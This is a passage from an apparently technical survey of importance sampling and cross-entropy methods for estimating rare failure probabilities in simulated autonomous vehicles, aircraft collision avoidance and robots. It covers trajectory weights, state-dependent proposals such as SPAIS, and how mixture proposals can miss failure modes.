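| 0.24 s | 432 ± 90 | 190 ± 31 | −2.5 |
| 0.25 s | 675 ± 113 | 452 ± 135 | −1.3 |

Seven of the eight cross-entropy estimates are below the plain ones, by 12 to 56 percent. These seven results are not independent, because a run that counts at 0.14 seconds also counts at every higher threshold for that car. A low estimate at one threshold can lower the estimates at nearby thresholds.

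Subtracting neighbouring rows avoids this overlap. For example, the difference between the rows for 0.15 and 0.19 seconds depends only on runs between those two values. This gives eight nearly independent comparisons. Two are low by about 2.4 and 2.5 standard errors, and the other six are within 1.6. If both methods were sound and their standard errors correct, chance would produce a total discrepancy this large about 4 percent of the time. This is moderate evidence of a problem, and the error would be in this direction if the sampling missed failures with large weights.

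The standard errors for the camera car indicate at least one such weight. Between 0.24 and 0.25 seconds, the cross-entropy estimate rises by 262 per million, so the weights of the additional failures add up to about 13. The standard error rises from 31 to 135 per million, so the squares of these weights add up to about 43. At least one weight must therefore be 43/13, or about 3.3, or higher. That run contributes at least 66 per million, more than all the failures at 0.22 seconds or less combined. Its weight is above 1, which means this kind of run is rarer under the proposal than under the nominal distribution.

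The limits on the Beta parameters do not prevent such weights. For a nominal Beta(2, 2) distribution and a Beta(α, β) proposal, the variance near the lower end depends on the integral of

$$\frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)} \propto x^{3-\alpha}(1-x)^{3-\beta},$$

which is infinite if α is 4 or more and failures occur all the way down to that end. The same holds for β at the upper end. The nominal speeds average 15 metres per second. If the cars behind are 20 percent faster on average, their mean rises to 18, and with β at least 1.5, α has to be at least 6. At most about one run in 100,000 would then start a given following car below 11.2 metres per second, although 4 percent of nominal runs do. If a slow following car can be present in a failure, the variance is infinite and a typical estimate is too low.

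### More failures, but not always a better estimate

O'Kelly and colleagues summarise their results as a gain of 2 to 20 times. This figure counts how many more dangerous runs the proposal finds than plain Monte Carlo, not how many fewer runs an equally precise estimate needs. Suppose a fraction Q of runs fail under the proposal. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\mathbf{1}\{S(x) \ge \gamma\}\, w(x)^2\right] \ge \frac{P^2}{Q} .$$

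For rare failures, the variance can therefore fall by at most a factor of about Q/P, the factor by which the number of failures increases. It falls that much only if all failures have the same weight.

For the lidar car, O'Kelly and colleagues report that the cross-entropy method produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling and lowered the variance by a factor of 2 to 16. The true variance cannot fall by a factor of 16 if failures are at most 10 times as common. The variance computed from samples can fall that far, but only if the cross-entropy estimate of the failure probability is at least about a fifth below the estimate from plain sampling. Part of the apparent gain in precision may therefore come from estimates that are too low.

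Randomness during the run limits the gain further. The imitation networks output a distribution for steering and throttle, and the simulator draws each action from it. The proposal does not alter these draws, so they cancel in the weight, but the same starting values and network weights can lead to failure in one run and not in another. Write r(x) for the probability that a run with parameters x fails. The cross-entropy fit then aims for the proposal p(x)r(x)/P, whose estimate has variance

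$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat P) = \frac{1}{N}\left(P \cdot \Pr_{x \sim p}\left[r(x) > 0\right] - P^2\right) .$$

If the parameters alone determine whether a run fails, the probability inside the brackets equals P and the variance is zero, as it is for the ideal proposal. But if every set of parameters has some chance of failure, that probability is 1 and the variance equals that of plain Monte Carlo.

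For example, suppose half of all starting conditions lead to failure 1 percent of the time and the other half 0.01 percent of the time. The cross-entropy target samples the dangerous half 100 times as often. Failures become almost twice as common as with ordinary sampling, but the estimate is no more precise. The variance is lowest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√r(x), which samples the dangerous half only 10 times as often and reduces the variance by 40 percent. The effect on the motorway estimates depends on how much the simulated drivers' actions vary from run to run.

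### Putting the gains on one scale

The studies' headline figures are for different quantities, namely miles, final runs and failures found. The studies can be compared by dividing the number of runs plain Monte Carlo needs by the number the cross-entropy method needs for the same relative error. For the motorway study, the table uses the ratio of the variances reported at 100,000 runs, taken at the threshold that gives the most favourable ratio among those tabulated for the lidar car.

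| Study and event | Approximate probability | Headline figure | Gain in final runs | Gain with fitting runs included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, conflict | 0.7% | 2,770 (miles) | 16 | 1.8 |
| Huang and colleagues, crash | 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 7,000 (final runs) | 7,000 | 1,700 |
| O'Kelly and colleagues, lidar car, 0.15 s | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3–10 (failures found) | 4.4 | 0.7 |

A gain below 1 means that plain Monte Carlo would have been more precise with the same total number of runs. Fitting the proposal for the lidar car took 500,000 runs, five times as many as the final estimate used. At 0.20 seconds, the cross-entropy estimate is slightly less precise than the plain one even if the fitting runs are not counted. With a larger final sample, fitting would take up a smaller share of the total runs. For the camera car, fitting took only 20,000 runs, and if the reported standard errors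 are reliable, the cross-entropy method is still more precise at the three strictest thresholds.

Even on this scale, the gains don't show which of the three proposals is best, because plain Monte Carlo needs more runs for rarer events. Huang and colleagues needed more than 20 times as many final runs as Zhao and colleagues needed for conflicts, yet their gain is over 400 times larger because their event is about 9,000 times rarer. The cut-in studies also alter only two disturbances, while the motorway study alters more than 400, and with that many the weights can become extremely unequal. A fair comparison would run the proposals on the same simulator and event, to the same precision.

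O'Kelly and colleagues also report a speed-up of 10 to 300 times the number of processors over real-world testing. This figure combines the gain from importance sampling with the speed of the simulator and the number of copies running in parallel, so it is weak evidence of how good the proposal is.

### Aircraft encounters and later work

Aviation studies use an encounter model where the driving studies use recorded cut-ins. The model is a probability distribution, fitted to radar data, that describes how two aircraft approach each other. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, searches simulated encounters for the most likely path to a collision. In 2016, Kim and Kochenderfer instead used the cross-entropy method to estimate the failure probability of aircraft collision avoidance systems.

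Later studies keep the importance weights but use more flexible proposals or wider scenarios. In 2021, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* extended importance sampling from single scenarios to accident rates in a whole driving environment. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues adjusted the proposal in the input space of a normalizing flow, a neural network that reversibly transforms simple random numbers into a more complicated distribution, in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025). They tested this method on autonomous racing and on a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground.

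Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, simulate such a system on an F-16 that starts in a dive at 950 feet. A run fails if the aircraft hits the ground or stalls. The disturbances are the initial roll and pitch angles and a drift in the sensors that measure them. The drift changes randomly at every time step, so the disturbances have 202 dimensions in total.

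They propose a mixture of eight Gaussians. A full covariance matrix in 202 dimensions has 20,503 separate entries, but with 10,000 runs per round and an elite fraction of 20 percent, each Gaussian has only about 250 elite samples on average. They therefore let each Gaussian vary freely in only eight directions and give it the same small variance in all the others, which reduces the covariance to about 1,600 numbers. They tested these restricted mixtures on five problems, including the F-16, fitting them both by cross-entropy and by a sequential sampling method. A restricted mixture had the smallest error relative to a plain Monte Carlo reference in every problem, and in three of the five that mixture was fitted by cross-entropy.

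## Disturbances at every time step

Sensor noise, gusts of wind and the behaviour of other drivers change throughout a run, so a longer run has more disturbances. A run with six disturbances at each of 200 time steps has 1,200 in total. The proposal can change the distribution each one is drawn from, and the importance weight must correct for every change.

### The weight of a trajectory

At time step t, the simulator is in state sₜ, which might consist of the positions and speeds of all the vehicles, and draws a disturbance xₜ. The system under test receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ, and the simulator moves to the next state, sₜ₊₁. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, by Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, allows all of these to be random. The nominal density of a complete trajectory τ is then

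$$p(\tau) = p(s_1) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid s_t)\; g(o_t, a_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, x_t) .$$

Here g is the joint density of the observation, the action and the next state, so it covers the sensors, the controller and the physics. The proposal replaces only the disturbance density, p(xₜ | sₜ), with another density, q(xₜ | sₜ). All the other factors appear in both p(τ) and q(τ), so they cancel in the importance weight:

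$$w(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)} .$$

The analyst needs only a simulator that accepts a chosen disturbance at each step, not a formula for the controller or the physics. The likelihood ratio for a run is a product over its time steps, and a step where the proposal equals the nominal distribution contributes a factor of 1. If the run ends in a collision, the product ends there too, because later disturbances can't change the outcome.

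The randomness that cancels still adds variance, as it did with the simulated drivers on the motorway. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier result that the variance is lower when the altered variables have more influence over what happens next. Treating as much of the randomness as possible as disturbances therefore helps. But every altered step multiplies the weight by another ratio, so small changes compound. A ratio of 0.9 at each of 200 steps gives a weight of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

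### What the proposal can depend on

The most direct extension of the cross-entropy method treats the whole sequence as one list of disturbances and fits a separate distribution for each time step. This can capture timing, such as a gust that matters only during landing, but the number of parameters grows with the length of the run. A Gaussian for 1,200 disturbances has 2,400 parameters if the disturbances are independent, while a full covariance matrix has about 720,000 separate entries. Kruse and colleagues fitted distributions over the whole sequence for their 202-dimensional F-16 problem. Mixtures of Gaussians with full covariance matrices, fitted by cross-entropy, underestimated the failure probability by 99.9 percent. Estimates from the restricted mixtures were 49 percent too low on average, with a standard deviation of 62 percentage points between trials.

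A proposal that uses the same distribution at every step needs very few parameters, however long the run. But it can't make a disturbance more likely at a particular moment or respond to what has already happened. A proposal that depends on the current state, q(x | s), can do both, and its number of parameters still doesn't grow with the length of the run.

The standard test problem for such proposals is an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor tries to keep upright while random pushes disturb it. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, explain that the motor is too weak to recover once the rod leans more than about 0.5 radians (29 degrees). A push to the right helps topple a rod that leans right but steadies one that leans left.

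Suppose a simplified pendulum receives 20 pushes, each equally likely to move it one notch left or right. It falls if it ends at least 18 notches from upright, which requires at least 19 pushes in the same direction. Of the 2²⁰ possible sequences, 42 lead to a fall, so the failure probability is 4.0 × 10⁻⁵.

Half of these sequences end in a fall to the left and half in a fall to the right. Across all falls, each push therefore goes right exactly half the time, and the cross-entropy fit returns the nominal distribution. Fitting a separate probability for each step gives the same result. If a small sample happens to contain only rightward falls, the fit makes 95 percent of pushes go right. Leftward falls then almost never occur, and the estimate is half the true probability.

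Now suppose the proposal depends on which way the pendulum is leaning. An upright pendulum is equally likely to be pushed in either direction, and a leaning one is pushed towards the side it leans to with probability c. With the best fit, c = 0.95, the pendulum falls in 75 percent of runs, equally often to each side.

| Proposal | Share of runs that fall | Runs for a relative error of 1% |
|---|---|---|
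| Nominal distribution | 0.004% | 250 million |
| Same distribution at every step | 0.004% | 250 million |
| Separate distribution for each step | 0.004% | 250 million |
| Distribution that depends on the lean | 75% | 15,000 |

A mixture can also solve this problem. If each run chooses at random between mostly rightward and mostly leftward pushes and keeps to that choice, about 14,000 runs are enough. This works because the direction of the fall can be chosen in advance. When the most dangerous disturbance depends on random events during the run, the proposal has to depend on those events too.

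With Gaussian pushes, a proposal that ignores the state can also use a larger variance. This makes falls to either side more common, but in many runs large pushes in opposite directions partly cancel out.

### The ideal state-dependent proposal

Let P_fail(s) be the probability that a run now in state s will end in failure. If the state and the disturbance together determine the next state s′, the ideal proposal, as the survey by Corso and colleagues gives it, is

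$$q^*(x \mid s) = p(x \mid s)\, \frac{P_{\text{fail}}(s')}{P_{\text{fail}}(s)} .$$

It makes each disturbance more common by the factor by which that disturbance raises the chance of failure. Each ratio in the weight is then P_fail(sₜ)/P_fail(sₜ₊₁). When these ratios are multiplied, every term cancels except the first and the last:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{P_{\text{fail}}(s_1)}{P_{\text{fail}}(s_{T+1})} = \frac{P_{\text{fail}}(s_1)}{1} .$$

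If all runs start in the same state, this is the failure probability P, so every run has the same weight and the variance is zero.

In the simplified pendulum, suppose the first ten pushes were all to the right. For a failure, at least nine of the remaining ten must also be to the right, which has a probability of 11/1,024. Another push to the right raises this to 20/1,024, so the ideal probability of pushing right is ½ × 20/11, or 91 percent. If one of the first ten pushes had been to the left, all the remaining ones would have to be to the right, and the ideal probability would be 100 percent. The ideal proposal therefore depends on the number of pushes remaining as well as on the lean.

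The failure probabilities satisfy a recursive equation in which P_fail(s) is the average of P_fail(s′) over the nominal disturbances. P_fail is 1 in a failed state and 0 once a run has ended safely. Solving this equation exactly would make sampling unnecessary, since the solution includes P_fail(s₁), the probability being estimated. Dynamic programming can solve it when there are few states, but not for a realistic simulator with many continuous variables, so practical methods learn an approximation to q*(x | s) from simulated runs.

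### State-dependent adaptive importance sampling

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer call their method State-dependent Proposal Adaptive Importance Sampling (SPAIS). Two neural networks take the current state as input and output the mean and covariance of a Gaussian proposal. Each network has two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units.

Like the improved cross-entropy method, SPAIS replaces the failure indicator in the ideal proposal with a smooth function, here a logistic curve:

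$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\, \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S(\tau) - \gamma)/\beta}} .$$

All the experiments use β = 0.01, which makes the fraction about 0.00005 for a run that misses the threshold by 0.1. The method then works as follows.

1. Train the networks to reproduce the nominal distribution, then draw N runs from the proposal. These form the kept set.
2. Draw N new runs from the current proposal. Store each run's failure measure and importance weight for the final estimate.
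3. Pair each new run τ′ with a kept run τ, and let the new run replace the kept one with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{\tilde w(\tau')}{\tilde w(\tau)}\right), \qquad \tilde w(\tau) = \frac{\tilde p(\tau)}{q(\tau)} .$$

4. Adjust the networks by gradient steps to increase the sum of ln q(xₜ | sₜ) over all time steps of all the kept runs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then estimate P from all the stored runs.

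Step 3 is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard way to sample from a distribution known only up to a constant. That constant cancels in the ratio, so the method doesn't need P. If the proposal stayed fixed, repeating the step would bring the distribution of the kept runs closer to the smoothed target.

The smoothing lets the search begin before any run has failed. Far below the threshold, the fraction is roughly e^((S−γ)/β), so bringing a safe run 0.1 closer to failure multiplies it by about 22,000. A more dangerous run usually replaces a less dangerous one, unless its disturbances have a much lower ratio of nominal to proposal likelihood. The final estimate uses the unsmoothed failure indicator.

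Step 4 turns the fit into ordinary supervised learning. A kept run of 200 steps supplies 200 examples, each pairing a state with the disturbance that occurred there.

SPAIS still minimises the same divergence as the cross-entropy method, but changes most of the procedure:

| | Cross-entropy method | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|
| Approach to the threshold | Rising intermediate levels | Fixed smoothing |
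| Correction for altered sampling in the fit | Importance weights | Metropolis–Hastings rule |
| Fit | Explicit formula where one exists | Gradient steps on neural networks |
| Final estimate | New runs from the last proposal | All runs from all rounds |

Replacing the weights in the fit matters for long runs. If one run in a hundred has 90 percent of the total weight, a weighted fit mostly reproduces that run. Under the Metropolis–Hastings rule, that run can fill only one of the hundred places in the kept set, although it may stay there for many rounds.

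Pooling all the rounds saves simulations, but, as with the square root rule, early rounds that contain no failures lower a typical estimate. The published algorithm also sets no minimum for the learned variance, so the network could learn a Gaussian with less than half the nominal variance at some step. This can make the variance of the estimate infinite.

### Four test problems

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer tested the method on four simulated systems:

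- **Pendulum.** Random torques push the rod, and a run fails if it leans more than 45 degrees.
- **Crosswalk.** An automated car approaches a pedestrian. The disturbances are the pedestrian's acceleration and errors in the position and speed that the car perceives.
- **Aircraft avoidance.** A system recommends climbs and descents to avoid another aircraft, whose vertical speed is the disturbance.
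- **F-16 ground avoidance.** The aircraft starts at 578 feet, pitched down 27 degrees and rolled 22 degrees. The disturbances are errors in the observed orientation and angular velocity.

| | Pendulum | Crosswalk | Aircraft avoidance | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps | 20 | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| Disturbances per run | 20 | 500 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Failure probability | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ |

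Each method had 50,000 runs per trial and ten trials per problem. The cross-entropy baseline fits one distribution that does not depend on the state and applies it at every step. The policy-gradient baseline is an earlier state-dependent method by Corso, Kim and colleagues. The table gives the deviation from the reference probability as a fraction of that probability, averaged over the trials, with its spread. The average absolute deviation is in brackets.

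| Method | Pendulum | Crosswalk | Aircraft avoidance | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | −0.39 ± 0.99 (0.81) | 0.15 ± 0.36 (0.28) | 0.30 ± 0.55 (0.54) | 0.39 ± 0.88 (0.74) |
| Cross-entropy | −0.54 ± 0.05 (0.53) | −0.22 ± 0.11 (0.22) | −0.18 ± 0.50 (0.26) | 0.63 ± 1.75 (1.13) |
| Policy gradient | −0.41 ± 0.28 (0.47) | −0.26 ± 0.55 (0.41) | −0.91 ± 0.10 (0.91) | −0.91 ± 0.45 (0.94) |
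| SPAIS | −0.04 ± 0.06 (0.06) | −0.02 ± 0.13 (0.09) | −0.05 ± 0.27 (0.18) | 0.06 ± 0.10 (0.09) |

On the pendulum, the cross-entropy baseline estimates about half of the true failure probability, as in the simplified example. Plots of its samples show only negative torques and falls to one side. Its ten estimates differ from each other by only a few percentage points, so repeating the experiment would not have revealed the error. SPAIS learns to push the rod further in the direction it already leans, and it finds falls to both sides.

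The learned disturbances in the other problems also depend on the situation. At the crosswalk, SPAIS sometimes slows the pedestrian, who then stays in front of the car longer. In the F-16, it increases the error in the observed roll angle just before the controller starts to pull up, which delays the manoeuvre. The average disturbance in the cross-entropy proposal is small, which suggests that this proposal relies on a wide spread to produce failures.

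The reference probabilities come from 10 million plain Monte Carlo runs. For the pendulum this means only about 200 observed failures, which gives the reference itself a relative error of about 7 percent. The SPAIS deviation of −0.04 is within this uncertainty, while the cross-entropy deviation of −0.54 is far outside it. The relative errors of the other three references are between 4 and 7 percent. (The earlier study by Corso, Kim and colleagues gives the same pendulum probability from 5 million runs, or about 98 failures. If the later study reused that figure, the relative error is 10 percent.)

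The spreads allow a rough comparison with plain Monte Carlo on the scale used for the driving studies. In theory, a plain Monte Carlo estimate of the pendulum's failure probability from 50,000 runs has a relative error of 1.01, because those runs contain about one failure on average. To match the SPAIS spread of 0.06, plain Monte Carlo would need about 280 times as many runs. The same calculation gives factors of about 20 for the crosswalk, 12 for aircraft avoidance and 30 for the F-16. These factors include the runs used for learning. But a spread measured from ten trials is uncertain by about a quarter, and it would probably miss errors that occur in only one trial in a hundred.

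The gain is smallest for aircraft avoidance, even though that problem has only 40 disturbances. This may be because an encounter model draws the other aircraft's starting position and speed at random, and SPAIS doesn't alter these draws. Even with the ideal disturbances, a run's weight would then be P_fail(s₁), which is much larger for some starts than for others.

### Learning the disturbances by policy gradient

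The method of Corso, Kim and colleagues stays closer to the original cross-entropy procedure. It keeps the elite fraction, the rising threshold and the importance weights, and changes only the proposal and the way of fitting it. The proposal is a neural network that depends on the state, and the fit follows the gradient

$$\sum_{i:\, S(\tau_i) \ge \gamma_k} w(\tau_i) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \ln q_\theta(x_{t,i} \mid s_{t,i}) ,$$

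where θ stands for the network's parameters and γₖ is the current level. This has the same form as the policy gradient in reinforcement learning, which makes a network's actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. Here the disturbances are the actions, and the importance weight of an elite run takes the place of the reward.

A single Gaussian network did not find both ways the pendulum can fall. With 50,000 runs, its average deviation was −0.51 ± 0.02, almost the same as the −0.52 ± 0.05 of a cross-entropy proposal that ignores the state. A state-dependent proposal can represent falls to both sides, but training also has to find both. SPAIS may do better because each place in its kept set changes separately, so the set can retain falls to both sides.

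Corso, Kim and colleagues therefore trained several networks. They assigned each run to the network most likely to have generated it, and updated each network using only its own runs. With two networks, each specialised in one side, the deviation fell to −0.04 ± 0.12, compared with −0.25 ± 0.21 for two cross-entropy proposals that ignored the state. The two-network result is close to the SPAIS result on the same kind of pendulum, so the later study's comparison understates what the policy-gradient method can do there. The later study doesn't state how many networks its baseline used.

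Two common ways to reduce variance did not help. In reinforcement learning, subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the average reward from each state, usually makes the gradient less noisy, but on the pendulum with two networks it raised the average absolute deviation from 0.10 to 0.93. The network may have been unable to learn the baseline values, which were smaller than the failure probability. Adding the nominal distribution as a defensive component raised the deviation from 0.10 to 0.21. Pretraining the networks to imitate the nominal distribution usually helped.

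Corso, Kim and colleagues also tried learning P_fail and computing the proposal from the ideal formula. With two networks, the average absolute deviation on the pendulum was 0.30, three times that of the policy-gradient version. Both versions failed in initial tests with many disturbances per step. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) had earlier taken a similar approach, using a Gaussian process to estimate the failure probability and a normalizing flow to generate the disturbances. It reports a smaller bias than its baselines, with orders of magnitude fewer samples, in driving scenarios and a simulated lunar landing.

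### Later work on vehicles and robots

In traffic, the disturbances at each step include the actions of other drivers, so the weight could have dozens of factors per step. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a driving test that avoids most of these factors. At critical moments, the test alters the behaviour of only the vehicle best placed to challenge the automated car. The other vehicles behave as in the nominal model, so each contributes a factor of 1. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* to estimate crash rates before large-scale deployment, alongside a separate test of basic driving skills.

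*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses trajectory weights both to train robots and to measure their failure rates. For a simulated four-legged robot, a learned risk score selects difficult terrain at each step from a grid of 10,000 cells. The weighted failure rate fell from 3.58 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ after six rounds of training and an adjustment to the rule that switches between the old and new controllers. The proposal samples uniformly with probability ε. If the nominal choice is also uniform, the ratio at each step is at most 1/ε, but the bound on the product over T steps is (1/ε)ᵀ, which is too large to be useful.

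They also tested a real robot arm that picks up a banana, varying only the banana's starting position. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.15 to 3.72 percent. The 50 trials had an effective sample size of 12.44, counting both successes and failures. At a failure rate of 3.72 percent, 12 equally weighted trials would contain less than half a failure on average, so the 3.72 percent estimate is very uncertain.

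Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, added noise at every time step to the position of a nearby car as perceived by a commercial self-driving truck. They found no collisions in 2,000 plain Monte Carlo runs, which took 26 hours. Under a disturbance policy trained by reinforcement learning, 94.6 percent of 300 runs ended in a collision. That rate is not an estimate of risk, and the study does not weight the runs to estimate a probability. The plain runs give only an upper bound on the collision probability under this noise model, about 0.15 percent with 95 percent confidence.

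*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned proposal to estimate how often a language model produces specified rare outputs. Each sampled output's weight is the product of one ratio per token, or piece of text. For outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo, even when training is counted.

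## Failure modes the proposal misses

The cross-entropy proposal missed half of the pendulum's falls, and a similar error can occur in any system with more than one failure mode. The estimate then leaves out a mode, but its error bar stays small and steady because it reflects only the failures in the sample.

### Half the probability, with a small error bar

Suppose a sensor error x follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the car fails when the error reaches 4 in either direction. The failure measure is S(x) = |x|, and the failure probability is 2 × 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ = 6.33 × 10⁻⁵. An analyst draws 10,000 runs from a Gaussian proposal with mean 4 and variance 1. About half of them fail, all with x ≥ 4. The estimate is about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 2.1 percent, and the effective sample size is about 1,800. The analyst cannot tell from these figures that the true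 probability is twice as large.

The estimate is still unbiased. A run from this proposal has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ of landing at −4 or below, and the average weight of such a run is about 5 × 10¹⁰. The product is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, exactly the missing half. But a leftward failure would appear in only about one in 160 billion repetitions of the experiment. The estimated probability in that repetition would be about 5 million, while in all the others it would be about half the true value. The true variance is about 70 billion times that of plain Monte Carlo.

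Arief, Bai and colleagues prove a general version in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021). Failures lie above γ and below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and the proposal has mean γ and variance 1. The estimate's true squared relative error grows exponentially with γ. But if the number of runs grows only polynomially in γ, the estimate settles near the probability of the failures above γ alone, and the squared relative error per run computed from the sample grows only in proportion to γ.

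Missing the left side can make the estimate much too low, even when k is greater than 1 and the left side's share of the failure probability vanishes as γ grows. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) gives an example equivalent to thresholds of 4 on the right and 4.04 on the left. A failure on the left is 84 percent as likely as one on the right, but a sample of 1,000 runs almost certainly misses the left side, which makes the estimate 46 percent too low.

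### Why the fit settles on one side

The exact cross-entropy fit should not miss a failure mode in this way, because its divergence heavily penalises a proposal that neglects likely failures. In the two-sided example, the failures have mean 0 and mean square 17.9, so the fitted Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 17.9 if both parameters are adjustable. About a third of its runs fail, with failures on both sides, and a relative error of 1 percent takes about 175,000 runs, compared with 158 million for plain Monte Carlo. If the variance is fixed at 1, the exact fit has mean 0 in every round, so the proposal never moves and the level stalls at 1.64.

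Because each fit uses a finite number of elite samples, chance can shift it to one side. With the fixed-variance proposal, 100 runs per round and ten elite samples, seven or more of the ten fall on the same side in the first round 34 percent of the time. If seven are on the right, the refitted mean is about 0.8. The next level is then about 2.1, and only 1.6 percent of the runs above it are on the left, so there is an 85 percent chance that all ten elite samples are on the right. The mean then moves to about 2.5, and the proposal almost never samples the left side. With 100 elite samples, such a lopsided first round almost never happens, and the mean usually stays near zero.

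More samples don't help when the easier levels themselves favour the wrong region. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, test a problem with two standard Gaussian disturbances. A run fails if x₁ reaches 4 or x₂ reaches 5, so x₁ accounts for 99 percent of the failure probability. But the failure measure rises at different rates in the two directions. As x₂ grows from 0 to 2, S rises steeply and then levels off. As x₁ grows, S barely changes until 3.5 and then rises steeply. The formula for S gives the following probabilities under the nominal distribution:

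| Level of S | Reached if x₁ is at least | Probability | Reached if x₂ is at least | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.69 | 1.6 | 5.5% | 1.61 | 5.4% |
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 0.023% | 1.8 | 3.6% |
| −0.3 | 3.7 | 0.011% | 2 | 2.3% |
| −0.1 | 3.9 | 0.0048% | 4 | 0.0032% |
| 0 (failure) | 4 | 0.0032% | 5 | 0.00003% |

About a tenth of nominal runs reach the first level, which favors neither direction. At levels −0.5 and −0.3, more than 99 percent of the qualifying runs have a large x₂, so a proposal fitted to them shifts toward the region that contributes little to the failure probability.

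Kinnear and DiazDelaO ran the improved cross-entropy method 100 times on this problem. With two disturbances, the estimates averaged 2.92 × 10⁻⁵, against a reference value of 3.18 × 10⁻⁵. They then replaced each disturbance with a scaled sum of 50 others, which leaves the failure probability unchanged. The average fell to 2.73 × 10⁻⁷, less than a hundredth of the reference and close to the probability of the x₂ region alone. The coefficient of variation among the 100 estimates was only 0.24.

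They found the same error in a model of two masses on springs, whose failures form two separate regions, one about three times as likely as the other. With 100 disturbances, the estimates averaged 7.94 × 10⁻⁶ with a coefficient of variation of 0.06, while the reference value was 2.48 × 10⁻⁵. The average is roughly what the less likely region contributes alone.

### Mixtures of proposals

A mixture proposal can place a separate distribution on each failure region:

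$$q(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, q_k(x) .$$

Each run comes from component k with probability πₖ, and the weight uses the density of the whole mixture. In the two-sided example, an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means 4.23 and −4.23, each with variance 1, needs about 45,000 runs for a relative error of 1 percent. The one-sided problem needs the same number, and the single wide Gaussian needs about four times as many.

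The logarithm of a sum doesn't split into separate terms, so the fit has no explicit formula. The usual method is expectation–maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

1. For each elite run i and component k, compute the probability that the component generated the run, rᵢₖ = πₖqₖ(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).
2. Refit each component with the usual formulas, using wᵢrᵢₖ in place of wᵢ, and set πₖ to its share of the total weight, Σᵢwᵢrᵢₖ/Σᵢwᵢ.

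Repeating the steps takes no new simulations and never lowers the weighted likelihood, but it can stop at a local maximum. If two components start with means of −1 and 1, a failure at 4 is about 3,000 times more likely to belong to the component on the right, so the components separate almost at once. If they start identical, they receive identical updates and never separate. Although a mixture can represent several failure regions, it learns only those that the elite samples have reached, so if every elite run is on the right, both components move there.

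The analyst also has to choose K, the number of mixture components. Too few can leave a region uncovered, while too many leave each component with little data. Gao and Karniadakis tested the improved method on a problem with four failure regions, two of which hold most of the probability. At the highest threshold, the average of 50 estimates was off by 4 percent with two components and by 58 percent with four. In a heat-conduction problem, going from one component to three raised the coefficient of variation from 0.044 to 0.303. Sometimes no moderate K is enough. Arief and colleagues used mixtures of 25 to 75 Gaussians for failures that lie in every direction outside a five-dimensional ball. The estimates were too low even though their reported errors were small, and the shortfall shrank as K grew.

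Safe-ICE, the version by Gao and Karniadakis, starts with 20 components and deletes those it doesn't need. It adds a penalty to the fit that favours unequal shares, which changes the update of the shares to

$$\pi_k^{\text{new}} = \pi_k^{\text{EM}} + \beta\, \pi_k \left(\ln \pi_k - \sum_{j} \pi_j \ln \pi_j\right) ,$$

where πₖ^EM is the ordinary update and β is the strength of the penalty. A component with a small share loses weight, and the algorithm deletes it if the new share is zero or less. Suppose three components have shares of 60, 35 and 5 percent, which the ordinary update would leave unchanged. With β = 1, the new values are 79, 27 and −6 percent, so the third component disappears. This helps if it was redundant, but it could also have been the only component on a small failure region. Gao and Karniadakis reset β to 1 in every round and then adjust it as the shares settle.

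Each component describes a vector of disturbances by its direction and its distance from the origin. The heavy-tailed part of Safe-ICE, which supplies all the runs in the first round, uses the same fitted directions but generates large distances more often. It therefore mainly adds samples further out along those directions, rather than in directions that the components have already stopped covering.

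One test is the two-sided problem in two dimensions, with 1,000 runs per round. The table gives how much the average of 50 estimates deviates from the true probability, with the coefficient of variation in brackets.

| Threshold | True probability | Safe-ICE | Improved method, K = 2 | Improved method, K = 5 |
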